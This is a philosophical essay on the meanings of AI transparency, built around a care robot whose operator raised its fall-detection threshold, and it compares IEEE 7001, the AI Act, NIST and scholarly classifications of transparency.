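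Energy disclosure is mostly voluntary. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. Two months later Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. Both figures are now old, and they are not comparable, because a few very demanding requests can raise an average without affecting a median. Altman also did not explain how OpenAI had calculated its figure, and Google's figure excluded the energy used to train the model.

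A figure per query can also obscure the total. At 0.24 watt-hours each, a hundred prompts a day would use less than 9 kilowatt-hours a year, which few people would notice on a bill. A billion prompts a day would require a constant supply of 10 megawatts. The per-query figure helps users judge their own impact, but people living near a data centre need to know the total. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but that documentation goes to the authorities on request.

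### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each participant had an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. In half of the cases where the adviser gained from a high estimate, the researchers told the participant so.

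Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when this conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret and $14 when there was none. They were also less accurate and earned less than estimators who did not know of the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because disclosure made them feel entitled to give biased advice.

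The care robot's operator could react in the same way. It might feel free to raise the threshold again, to 0.75, because it has put up a notice about silent falls. Even the hard silent fall that scores 0.72 would no longer bring a nurse. The notice would still be true, and the patient would have no way of knowing that the risk had grown. The operator would find it harder to conceal the change if the notice gave the threshold or the share of test falls that the robot misses.

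One reply to the experiment is that its advisers could not give up their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Similarly, an operator that had to publish its reason for raising the threshold might have left it at 0.65, even if no patient would have read the disclosure.

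How an interest is disclosed also matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes followed advice they distrusted because refusing it would imply that the adviser was dishonest. They felt less pressure to comply when a third party made the disclosure or when they could decide in private. Chatbot users may also feel less of this pressure, but the ineffective labels in the e-book experiments suggest that removing it would not solve the whole problem.

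The experiment does not support secrecy either. When advisers did not disclose their conflict of interest, estimators still received inflated advice and had no reason to doubt it. The best result came from paying advisers for accuracy, which suggests that removing a conflict is better than disclosing it.

### Transparency or fair dealing

An undisclosed interest can reasonably be treated as a transparency problem, because it prevents the affected person from finding out something about the system that matters to them, which fits the definition of opacity. Campaigners against corruption were also using the word "transparency" well before researchers applied it to neural networks. Wortham, in *What's that robot thinking?*, connects the two uses of the word by treating the fourth robotics principle as a reason to show people a robot's decisions. His viewers misread a simple robot although nobody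 had set out to mislead them, so a rule against deliberate deception would not have been enough.

Hidden costs and undisclosed interests arguably belong under honesty and fair dealing, because disclosure often doesn't remedy the complaint. An overpriced extra is still overpriced after the hotel advertises it, and a manufacturer that openly exploits a lonely customer's attachment to a toy is still exploiting it. Calling the problem a lack of transparency could let a company treat a notice as a full answer. Consumer law and professional ethics already have rules against deception, exploitation and secret commissions, which restrict what a seller may do as well as what it may conceal.

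Danaher observes that transparency can be desirable even where nobody is deceived, as with bias in a robot's decisions. A seller can also deal unfairly without hiding anything. The demands for transparency and fair dealing therefore overlap, but one can separate them in practice by asking whether telling the person would settle the complaint. A patient who can shout may accept a cheaper robot once they know it may not count a silent fall. A patient who cannot speak would learn from the same notice only that the operator is saving money by leaving them less safe, and would still need a lower threshold for counting falls, or a nurse.

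## How scholars and standards have divided transparency

Several classifications divide transparency by audience, because the same information helps some people more than others. A notice about silent falls, for example, helps a patient who can shout more than one who cannot, and it is little use to an accident investigator. Other classifications divide transparency by time, by what has to happen before information reaches people, or by the kind of demand people make when they use the word. None of them matches the six senses, and comparing them shows what each leaves out.

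### Audiences

Charisi and colleagues say that designers have to work out what must be transparent to whom, and how. They distinguish four groups: users, regulators (including accident investigators), ethicists and lawyers, and society as a whole. Their paper came out of a week of discussions in 2016 between philosophers and engineers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, on how to build machines that behave ethically.

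They write mainly about a robot's ethical rules. They suggest that users of a care robot might choose among a few preset options, though they warn that many people would keep the default. The care robot's threshold could be set this way. A patient who would rather have false alarms than be left lying on the floor could choose 0.65. In the example, the operator chose the threshold for everyone.

Alan Winfield, who took part in this work, listed five groups in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), where he also thanked his Dagstuhl colleagues. He kept users, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society, and separated safety certification agencies from accident investigators. The separation makes sense because a certifier examines the design and test results, while an investigator also needs the records of the accident.

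Other lists add people with a commercial stake. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) adapts a table by Adrian Weller that includes developers and deployers. A developer wants to find errors, while a deployer may want users to feel comfortable enough to keep using the system, or may explain a recommendation to persuade them to buy the product. Some transparency therefore serves the organisation that provides it, which is not clear from a list of audiences alone.

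Felzmann and colleagues also point out that a hospital robot has several kinds of user. Managers decide to buy it, staff work with it, and relatives may decide whether a patient should have it. A daughter who agreed to the care robot on her father's behalf would need to know about silent falls as much as he does.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

Winfield's five groups became the basis of a technical standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each group. IEEE (2022) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021, which covers care robots among other systems. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the standard's levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent.

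The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. The practical requirements differ between stakeholder groups.

| Group | Where the levels start | What higher levels involve |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A simulation, then answers to "why" and "what if" questions |
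| Public and bystanders | A robot that identifies itself as a machine | Warnings and information about the data it records |
| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker checked the system | A simulation, source code, materials for repeating the tests |
| Accident investigators | A recording of the situation around the robot | A log of inputs, decisions and reasons, with tools to display it |
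| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | An ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, full audit trails |

To rate the care robot, suppose that a manual in the patient's room correctly describes version 2.3, including what happens after a silent fall, but the patient has not read it. Suppose also that the robot has no simulation and cannot answer questions.

Suppose also that an investigator can play back the robot's recording of its sensor signals from the minutes around a fall. The robot's log follows an open standard and lists the time, the readings, any commands and calls, the decision not to call, and the reason for that decision, which was a score of 0.67 against a threshold of 0.70. The manufacturer supplies no tools for displaying the log. The two ratings below use the shortened definitions for robots that Winfield and colleagues give.

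| Level | For the user | Present? | For the investigator | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User manual | Yes | Recording that can be played back | Yes |
| 2 | Interactive visualisation or simulation | No | Time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs | Yes |
| 3 | "Why did you just do that?" function | No | Log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | Yes |
| 4 | "What would you do if …?" function | No | Reasons for those decisions | Yes |
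| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools for visualising the log | No |

The robot therefore reaches level 1 for the user and level 4 for the investigator. The standard treats the groups as independent and gives each a separate rating. Adding the two ratings would give 5, the same total as for a robot with the ratings reversed. That second robot could have told the patient before the fall that silence lowers the score, but an investigator would have learned much less from its records.

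A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so the manual alone would make the care robot compliant. Winfield and colleagues say a bare claim of compliance would mislead people and that a proper statement lists the ratings for all the groups.

Even a rating for one group needs careful interpretation. The user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer a simulation instead of a manual. For an imaginary robot teddy bear that has both, Winfield and colleagues record the levels as "1, 2". The investigator levels are cumulative, so if the care robot kept its log but had no recording to play back, a strict reading would put it at 0, although the log alone would be enough to explain the missing call.

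That order could also encourage manufacturers to record more of a patient's room than they need. But in another of the paper's examples, a hospital vacuum cleaner must reach level 3 for investigators without storing personal data, so the recording apparently doesn't have to show anyone.

An assessor checks whether each feature is demonstrably present. This makes the test objective, but the robot can keep its level 1 even if a patient mistakenly believes that any fall brings a nurse. The honesty requirement adds some protection. If the manual still gave the threshold as 0.65, users would wrongly expect a call at 0.67, and the robot's level for users should arguably drop to 0.

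The vacuum cleaner example also shows how to choose a level. Its makers justify leaving out the higher levels on the grounds that it has few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. Leaving out level 4 would be harder to justify for the care robot, since one of the draft's sample questions for that level is "Robot: what would you do if I fell down?" The reply "I would call a nurse" would be false for some silent falls. A language model could easily produce a fluent reply today, so an assessor should compare the robot's replies with what it does.

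The standard covers design traceability mainly through its levels for certifiers and lawyers. Neither of the rating's two sets of levels requires anyone to monitor the robot's state while it runs. Bystanders can learn what data a robot collects, but the published outline of the levels mentions no prices or commercial interests. The operator's saving helped cause the missed call, so it seems relevant under the draft's definition. But that definition covers information from the system or its designers, and the operator who raised the threshold did not design the robot.

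### Before and after a decision

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, divide transparency by time. *Prospective* transparency means telling people beforehand how a system works and what it will do with their data. *Retrospective* transparency means being able to establish afterwards how and why it reached a particular decision. They base the division on the GDPR, which requires organisations to say in advance who is processing which data, when and for what purpose. They cite the recital that mentions an explanation as the basis for retrospective transparency.

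With the care robot, the patient would learn in advance that a silent fall may not bring a nurse, and the family could later find out how the score came to 0.67. The division clearly separates interactive transparency from explainability, and it puts the disclosure of data collection, which is part of cost transparency, on the prospective side. But retrospective transparency covers both inspecting a decision's steps and explaining them, so it does not distinguish a robot that keeps good logs from one that can explain its decisions. Runtime monitoring has no obvious place in this division because it matters during the fall.

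When a system changes, "beforehand" becomes ambiguous. A patient who received an accurate account of the robot before version 2.3 would have had a wrong one afterwards. Poretschkin and colleagues address this problem in their catalogue for assessing AI, which divides transparency into four risk areas: users and affected persons, experts, auditability, and "control of dynamics", which covers the risk that transparency requirements, or the methods for meeting them, change. The areas are divided partly by audience and partly by other principles, but the last would prompt an assessor to ask whether anyone had updated the manual.

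Telling people in advance how a system works does not show that it works well. Felzmann and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and Mittelstadt for a right to *reasonable inferences*, which would require an organisation to justify certain high-risk conclusions about people before acting on them. The organisation would have to say why it needs the data and the inference, and whether its methods are accurate and statistically reliable. If this right applied to the care robot, the operator would have to show how many real falls score between 0.65 and 0.70 before it stopped calling nurses for scores in that range.

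*Robots and Transparency* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who argue that users need to know beforehand what a robot would do in critical states, where its action matters, but not in every state. For example, a patient could manage without being told what the robot does on quiet nights if somebody explained what it would do when the patient fell hard and made no sound.

Giving people more information about a robot does not reliably improve their opinion of it. In the studies that Felzmann and colleagues review, more information had little effect on some judgements, such as who deserves credit or blame, and in one case it gave people a worse impression of the robot. These findings are an argument against disclosure only if its purpose is to improve people's opinion of the robot.

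In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann and colleagues conclude that transparency is better understood as communication between a provider and a user, and that its value depends partly on whether the user finds the provider trustworthy. For example, a reassuring notice might mean less to a patient who knew that the operator saves money on false alarms.

### Four facets and three kinds of demand

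*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) examines what has to happen before information about a system is useful to people. The facets are explanation, mediation, literacy and the legal framework, and they build partly on Burrell's three forms of opacity.

Larsson and colleagues distinguish *explanation*, which covers methods for making a system's workings understandable, from *mediation*, which is how those explanations are communicated, including the choice of words, pictures and symbols. They separate the two because a sound method can still mislead people. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when a model was malfunctioning.

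*Literacy* is what the audience needs in order to use the information. Larsson and colleagues see a danger in making this the individual's responsibility. A company could publish privacy policies that few people understand, then blame its customers for not understanding them. A hospital would be doing something similar if it offered patients a course on weighted sums instead of simply telling them that silence lowers the score.

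The fourth facet is transparency as a form of governance, in which the law weighs disclosure against other interests. A company may want to protect a trade secret, for example, or stop people from gaming its system. One compromise is to let an authority inspect the system in confidence, but the authority needs enough staff to do this. When the AI Act was still a draft, the plan was for 1 to 25 extra full-time posts in each member state, which critics called "dangerously optimistic".

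These four facets are useful for finding out why disclosure failed. A fact about silent falls can get lost at any of them, and a different person has to act in each case. The engineers may not have worked out which falls the robot misses. They may know, but the notice may say only that the robot "assesses" each fall. The notice may be clear to a nurse but not to the patient. Or the operator may keep the threshold secret.

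But the facets mostly concern how information reaches people rather than which information they need. Someone using them as a checklist might never ask for a log of the readings or a live display of the score. Larsson and colleagues discuss online advertising and consent to data collection, which overlap with cost transparency, but they do not treat the provider's commercial interest as a separate facet.

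Transparency can also be divided by the type of demand. Greif, in *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and *epistemic* norms, which concern what counts as knowing or understanding something. For the care robot, a technical requirement might be that the software log the threshold. An ethical demand might be that patients learn who benefits from it. An epistemic norm would define what patients have to grasp to count as understanding the robot. Greif argues that answering the technical, ethical and political demands depends on clarifying the epistemic norms.

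Greif starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know all of its relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of being they are, they cannot know them all. Greif adds that people differ in what they know and in what they want from a system, and that there is often no common standard for which elements are relevant.

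The same paper distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents. An engineer could trace every calculation in the rival manufacturer's neural network and still not know which aspect of a fall it represented. Releasing the network's parameters would help explain how it operates but might not help explain what it represents.

Greif's three kinds of demand cover all six senses but don't distinguish between them. For example, a requirement for a log and a requirement for a live display are both technical demands. Andrada and colleagues' distinction between seeing into a tool and seeing through it has the same limit, because seeing into a system covers almost everything from its data to its energy use.

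### Official definitions

Governments and standards bodies define transparency with different scopes. The AI Act's non-binding Recital 27 takes up the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group. It defines transparency as covering traceability and explainability, as well as telling people that they are dealing with AI, deployers what a system can and cannot do, and affected people what their rights are.

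The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, defines transparency more narrowly in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks. There, transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so.

The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that different stakeholders may need about an AI system. The related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines a system as transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. The taxonomy helps a buyer and a supplier agree on what "appropriate information" includes.

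| Text | What transparency centres on | Where explainability belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | Traceability, explainability, and informing users, deployers and affected people | Inside transparency |
| IEEE P7001 | Honest, meaningful information about the causes of behaviour | Inside, as the part accessible to non-experts |
| NIST framework | Available information about the system and its outputs | Beside it, as a separate characteristic |
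| ISO/IEC vocabulary | Appropriate information for the relevant stakeholders | Beside it, with its own definition |

Even within the AI Act, "transparency" covers duties as different as Article 13's instructions for deployers and Article 50's disclosures that something is AI or made by AI. A supplier that promised a hospital "transparency as defined in the AI Act" could mean a manual, a label identifying the system as AI, or everything listed in Recital 27. None of the four definitions mentions prices or commercial interests, although "information about the system" is broad enough to include them.

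When someone relies on the word "transparency" alone, it matters whether the term includes explainability. NIST separates transparency, which concerns what happened, from explainability, which concerns how a decision was made, and *interpretability*, which concerns why it was made, in terms of its meaning for the user. Under that scheme, a supplier could deliver a transparent care robot that never explained a missed call.

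Defining transparency to include explainability doesn't solve the problem. The draft of IEEE 7001 defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making. This is broader than an explanation of one output, and a general manual can provide some of it. A robot can therefore earn a score for transparency to its users without ever answering the family's question. A hospital that wants that question answered should ask for that explicitly, whichever definition it adopts.

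### Writing a requirement and assessing one

The best starting point for writing a requirement is to combine the divisions by audience and by time, so that the writer has to state who needs to know something and by when. It is also worth justifying any levels left out, as the draft standard does, so that gaps are deliberate. But the writer still has to specify the information itself. "Users must receive prior information" gives an audience and a time but doesn't mention silent falls.

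A usable requirement for the care robot might read: "Before the first night, and after every change to the threshold, the operator must tell the patient which falls may not bring a nurse." Larsson and colleagues' facets would then help the writer check whether the patient could understand the message. Recital 27 is less useful at this stage because it calls for "appropriate" traceability and explainability without defining what is appropriate for a fall alarm.

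For assessing a system, IEEE 7001 is the most useful of these schemes because it turns a broad demand into features an assessor can look for. It also rates transparency for users and investigators separately, so a good rating for investigators can't hide a poor one for users. Its weakness is that a feature can be present but not work. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) noted that the draft AI Act did not say how to account for an explanation's actual effects on users, and recommended measuring those effects with participants from various stakeholder groups.

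The same paper proposes assessing an AI system and its explanation tool as one unit, because the tool adds complexity of its own. It also raises the question of whether the whole system would need recertifying after an update to the tool. For the care robot, an update to the system itself is more pressing, because a new threshold can make an unchanged manual false. The assessor should therefore check the threshold and the manual together after each new version.

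The assessor could then test whether patients who received the operator's message can predict what the robot would do. If most of them still expect a nurse to come after a silent fall that scores 0.67, the robot can keep its level 1 for the manual, but the operator needs to rewrite the message.

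## Whether a single definition can work

A hospital that tells its supplier who must learn what about silent falls, and by when, hardly needs the word "transparency" in the contract. Legislators and researchers go on using the word, though, and a shared definition might stop them from talking past one another. An argument that they will not find one has three premises:

1. No sense of transparency implies another.
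2. Serving one sense can harm another.
3. A definition wide enough to cover every sense gives no test, and a definition precise enough to test leaves some senses out.

The conclusion is that no single definition can work.

### Six robots with one sense each

Any of the six senses might imply any of the other five, which makes 30 possible implications. Six variants of the care robot can test them all, provided each variant is transparent in one sense and not in the other five.

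| Only sense present | The variant | How hard to construct |
|---|---|---|
| Design traceability | The operator's locked files show who chose 0.70 and why. The robot keeps no log, and nobody tells patients or nurses anything. | Easy |
| Interactive transparency | The patient has learned that falls on the tiles bring a nurse and falls on the carpet do not, but has no idea why. | Fairly hard |
| Runtime monitoring | A second program watches the score and sounds an alarm if it stops just short of the threshold. It gives no reason and stores nothing. | Easy |
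| Forensic transparency | A neural network replaces the formula. A sealed recorder keeps every reading and internal number, but nobody knows what the numbers mean. | Hard, unless the formula goes |
| Explainability | For one minute after a fall, a button gives the true reason for what the robot did. The robot then erases its readings, and its weights change every night. | Hard |
| Cost transparency | A notice says that one fall in ten brings no nurse, and how much this saves the operator. It does not say which falls. | Hard |

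All six robots are possible, so the first premise is true. But some of them are very contrived, because in practice the senses depend on one another.

Explanations depend on records. The robot with the button, for example, keeps a log of its readings for a minute so that it can give its reason. Explanations also tend to improve predictions. A patient who hears that their silence counted against them will expect less from the robot if they fall silently again. That lesson is useless only because the weights change every night.

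With the ordinary formula, anyone who can read a record of the readings, the score and the threshold can also explain why no nurse came, so the forensic variant needed a network that nobody can interpret. The patient who predicts from the floor covering is also unusual, because people who predict a machine well often understand part of the reason for its behavior. In this case, the floor is a clue because tiles cause a harder impact. A notice about a burden is most useful when it specifies who will bear it and when, which for this robot means specifying which falls it misses.

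An operator that keeps good records also has much of the material it needs for explanations. Buying an explanation tool and keeping no records is riskier, because nobody can later check whether the explanations were true.

The first premise by itself gives little support to the conclusion. Being a boat does not imply being a bicycle, yet "vehicle" covers both with one meaning. Likewise, the six senses of "transparency" could be independent of one another and still be kinds of the same thing.

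### Conflicts between senses

A true explanation can make someone worse at predicting the robot. Suppose a night nurse has noticed that the robot calls after very hard falls, and expects a call whenever the impact is 0.9 or more. On the five test falls used earlier to score the patient's predictions, this rule is right four times and fails only when the patient moves at once. The operator then explains, truthfully, that a cry would have brought a nurse on the night of the missed fall. If the nurse concludes that the robot calls whenever patients shout and only then, the score drops to three out of five, because the nurse now wrongly expects no call after the hard silent fall and a call after the slide from the bed.

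The patient expected a nurse every time and was right about two falls. With the same rule, the patient would be right about three. Whether the explanation makes predictions worse therefore depends on what the listener believed before.

Full documentation can also hide what a user needs. If the operator gives the patient its whole technical file, the patient may miss the sentence about silent falls. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Alex Mei, Michael Saxon and colleagues list information overload alongside deception as a practice that works against transparency. Their example is a developer who gives users a model's training settings instead of information they can use. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) argue in *AI and transparency* that if a company gave users all the data its system held on them, the volume could conceal which items mattered to the algorithm.

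Monitoring can interfere with anticipation in a less obvious way. Suppose the second program sends a nurse whenever the score stops between 0.65 and 0.70. Patients would see nurses arrive after some silent falls and would naturally credit the robot. If the hospital later switched the program off, patients would be relying on a robot that had never worked as they thought. Other conflicts have already come up. A detailed log reduces privacy, and disclosure can encourage biased advice.

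People also want different things from transparency. Mei and colleagues observe that a company may explain a system to lead users into some action, while users want to judge whether the system deserves their trust. The same explanation could serve both aims or only the company's. Aula and Erkkilä see a tension between accountability, which means regulating AI, and trust, which means getting people to accept it.

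Many of these conflicts disappear if different people receive different information. The regulator can have the technical file, while the patient gets a single page. The nurse needed one more sentence that said a cry helps but does not guarantee a call. The conflict with privacy is harder to remove, because a record of a patient's movements is intrusive whoever holds it.

The second premise is true, but it does not show that "transparency" has several meanings. A locked door keeps intruders out and slows people down in a fire. Both effects concern safety, yet nobody concludes that "safety" is ambiguous. The premise does rule out a policy of simply asking for more transparency, since a change that increases transparency for one purpose may reduce it for another.

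### Too wide or too narrow

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. If a law required only that someone be able to find out something about the system, a sticker with the robot's serial number would comply. The law could instead require the robot to store its readings, score, threshold and version for six months. An assessor could check this in an afternoon, but a patient who expected a nurse to come after any fall would be no better off.

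Larsson and Heintz prefer the term "transparency in AI" to the narrower "algorithmic transparency". The care robot example supports the wider term, because the operator's reason for raising the threshold is not in the algorithm. But the wider term does not specify what an assessor should test. IEEE 7001 avoids the choice between the two terms by setting separate levels for each group, and Recital 27 avoids it by listing several duties under "transparency".

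*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) adopts a suggestion from earlier research that the uses of "transparency" share only a family resemblance. Some members of a family may have the same nose and others the same walk, without any feature that all of them share. If the uses of "transparency" are related in this way, they have no common feature for a definition to capture, and the third premise follows.

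### One relation with open places

The best reply is that the six senses do have something in common, which is easy to miss because ordinary sentences about transparency leave most of it out. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about something is available and accessible to an audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. Each of these conditions could fail separately for the family asking about the missed call.

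| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Available | The robot kept no readings. |
| Accessible | The operator has the readings but refuses to release them, or puts them in a footnote that nobody finds. |
| Understandable | The family receives a file of sensor codes. |
| Relevant | The family receives a clear account of how the robot charges its battery. |

Hayes and colleagues call transparency a state of affairs to separate it from openness, which is an attitude. If an employee leaked the change history, the threshold would become transparent to the family even though the operator had not been open. An operator could also be completely open and publish everything it had, and the family could still learn nothing from it.

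Humphreys defines opacity by what somebody knows at a given time. Hayes and colleagues largely follow Claus Beisbart, who defines it as the barriers to knowing. If a patient has a clear manual for the robot by the bed but has not opened it, the robot is opaque to that patient on Humphreys's definition but probably not on Beisbart's, because nothing stops the patient from reading the manual.

Hayes and colleagues' definition has three open places: the object, the audience and the purpose. Humphreys's definition of opacity suggests a fourth, the time. The general form is then

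*X* is transparent to person *A* at time *t* for purpose *P*.

"Useful" works similarly. A ladder is useful to someone, at some time, for some purpose, but it would be odd to say that "useful" means something different for ladders than for spoons. On this view, the six senses of "transparency" are six ways of completing one sentence. For forensic transparency, for example, *X* is the robot's state that night, *A* is an investigator, *t* is afterwards and *P* is establishing what happened.

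Mei and colleagues fix the audience and the purpose in advance. The information is for users and other stakeholders, so that they can decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy. It must be understandable to them, help explain behaviour that users have encountered when using the system, and be honest. Honest information is true, as comprehensive as necessary, and not intended by the system's builders or owners to deceive.

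This is specific enough to test. A hospital could check whether patients rely on the robot for the falls it handles well and take precautions against the others. But the definition is less useful to people who are not users. Mei and colleagues accept, for example, that the details needed to reproduce a system's results are not necessarily relevant to its users, though an investigator may depend on them. They offer their definition as a "north star", or ideal, and still ask researchers to say which kind of transparency they mean, so their proposal supports the third premise more than it refutes it.

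Hayes and colleagues also give a narrower definition, of *moral transparency*, with a different purpose. The audience must be able to explain how the object supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. In their example, a civil society organisation asks a lender to show that its credit-scoring tool is fair, and the lender only has to supply enough information to settle that question.

By this standard, a developer need not always reveal how an algorithm works if it can show that the algorithm will do no harm, although Hayes and colleagues think the standard counts against opaque algorithms where the risk is high. A hospital with excellent test results for a neural network might satisfy a regulator this way, but not a family asking about one fall. Fixing the purpose has again made the definition easier to apply, but it leaves out people like the family.

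### Senses that fit badly

Cost transparency can fit the general form because the object need not be the algorithm. Hayes and colleagues distinguish transparency *of* an algorithm from transparency *concerning* it, which includes the organisation that uses it. The object can therefore be the operator's saving, the audience can be the patient, and the purpose can be deciding whether to accept the robot.

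The fit is still imperfect, because cost transparency requires only that no costs or interests be hidden. Suppose a charity supplies the robots free, collects no data and has no financial interest in the threshold. The robot is then cost-transparent in those respects even if the charity tells patients nothing. By Hayes and colleagues' definition, it is not transparent in those respects until patients can find out these facts. Their definition seems better, since a patient who cannot tell the charity from the cost-cutting operator has good reason to be suspicious of both.

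Automated monitoring raises a different problem, because a program that reads the score every second does not understand anything in the way a nurse does, and so probably can't be an audience. If it can't, the robot becomes transparent only when the monitor's alarm reaches a person.

Transparency-in-use does not fit at all. It also involves a thing, a person and an activity, since a hammer can be transparent to a carpenter driving a nail. But here "transparent" means that the carpenter stops noticing the hammer, and no amount of relevant information about hammers would bring that about. Hayes and colleagues explicitly exclude this use of the word, while Andrada and colleagues count it as transparency.

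Two uses of "transparency" therefore don't share a meaning just because both require an object, a person and a time to be specified. "Annoying" requires the same three things, but means something different. The definition can unite the six senses only because they all concern what somebody can find out, and anyone who adopts it has to accept that "transparency" has at least one other meaning.

### Whether the separate tests come back

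The definition requires information to be *sufficient* for a purpose, so an assessor still needs separate tests for different purposes. A prediction test can show whether the patient knows enough, but not whether an investigator could reconstruct the night's events from the log. The definition also leaves open how many correct predictions are enough.

Transparency can take several forms even when the only question is what should be made transparent. *Transparency of What?* considers only that question and identifies four forms: transparency about an algorithm's uses and goals, its data, its model and its decisions. Hayes and colleagues cite Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò, who divide transparency by what an assessor wants to know: whether the goal is worthwhile, whether the developer translated it correctly into machine language, how well the system performs, and whether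 it applies the same rules every time.

The general form is still useful because it can reveal demands that a list has missed. None of the six senses squarely covers performance. A regulator might want to know what share of real falls the robot misses across all its hospitals, which goes beyond any one output or night. The six senses also don't squarely cover consistency. The operator might need to prove that every ward was running version 2.3, even if the threshold remained secret. A definition with open places can include both questions without the new entries that a fixed list would need.

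The third premise is therefore only half right. A wide definition can describe what transparency is without being empty, since it excludes the unread footnote, the incomprehensible file and the account of the battery. But it cannot serve as a test until somebody completes it, and each way of completing it gives a different test. The three-premise argument therefore shows that a legislator must do more than write "systems shall be transparent", but it does not refute a philosopher who thinks that the word has one meaning when applied to information.

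### Seeing and being told

Both replies require information that its audience can understand, so somebody usually has to select and rephrase it. Some legal scholars object that this replaces visibility with communication, because people get an organisation's description of something it keeps out of sight instead of seeing the original documents or data. The organisation therefore decides what they learn.

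The older political ideal of transparency was closer to visibility. Aula and Erkkilä cite a Swedish law of 1766 that granted the right to publish government documents, so people could read the documents themselves rather than a ministry's summary. Most states at the time practised bureaucratic secrecy.

The scholars mainly criticized the draft of the AI Act. Under the Act, providers write the instructions for deployers and usually assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code in some circumstances, but confidentiality rules restrict what they may pass on. The criticism is somewhat weaker against the final Act, which added a right to complain to the authorities and, in Article 86, a right to an explanation. But deployers and the public still receive most of their information in the provider's own words.

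Readers cannot judge whether a summary is sufficient without knowing what it omits. For example, the operator truthfully told the family that the robot worked as designed, but only someone with the change record would notice that this reply leaves out the money saved.

Patients could often do little with raw records themselves, but a lawyer, journalist or researcher could use them on the patient's behalf. The definition allows for this, since any of them can be the audience. Hayes and colleagues think that when a company withholds information from the public for good reasons, at least one agency with real powers should have fuller access. It would be worth stating in any requirement that someone independent of the operator must be able to compare the operator's account with the original records.

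The contrast between the two ideals is also less sharp than it looks. Even a seemingly raw log depends on somebody's decision about whether to include the score or only the words "no call". The older meaning of "transparent", that one could see through something, doesn't settle the matter either. People can extend a word for good reasons, and a family looking at a file of sensor codes can see the file but doesn't get much from it.

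### Knowing without control

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a different objection to the visibility ideal. Their paper, *Seeing without knowing*, argues that people sometimes mistake being able to see a system for being able to know how it works and govern it, and presents ten limitations of the ideal. Two of these, in Murray-Rust and colleagues' summary, are that the ideal assumes a system won't change while people examine it and that visibility can give people false confidence.

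Aula and Erkkilä similarly argue that an AI system consists of people and machines that keep changing one another's behaviour, so each part gives only a partial view and no part is the ultimate source of an output. In the case of the missed fall, even the manufacturer's and the operator's files together would not show what the patient believed about silent falls.

Hayes and colleagues' definition already requires information to be understandable, not just visible. Adding time to the definition also helps with systems that change. But neither gives people control over a system they know about. The patient who cannot speak could read the notice about silent falls and still have no say in how the system is run.

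I doubt that a definition should close that gap.

An airline that tells passengers why their plane is late has been transparent, even if they can't do anything about the delay. Ananny and Crawford's objection is stronger as a warning about what transparency can achieve than as a reason to define it differently. A regulator that wants patients to have control has to grant it separately, for instance through a right to a lower threshold.

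### Plural transparencies for city services

Murray-Rust and colleagues do include the power to act in their concept. They write about *civic AI*, the systems that cities use for decisions on matters such as benefits and parking fines, and they argue that different people need different transparencies for different questions. They call a transparency *meaningful* if someone can technically produce it, it relates to people's lived experience, and it supports the possibility of action. For the care robot, these three conditions distinguish between disclosures that might otherwise look alike.

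| Disclosure | Can the operator produce it? | Does it relate to the patient's experience? | Can the patient act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, for most patients | Yes | No | No |
| Notice about silent falls, for a patient who can shout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same notice, for a patient who cannot speak | Yes | Yes | Only if the hospital offers an alternative |
| Full account of why a neural network missed a fall | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps |

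The answers depend on the audience as well as the disclosure. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of freedom of information requests. Many individuals find these requests as opaque as the organisation they are asking about, but a committed group of citizens can use them to get information it cares about.

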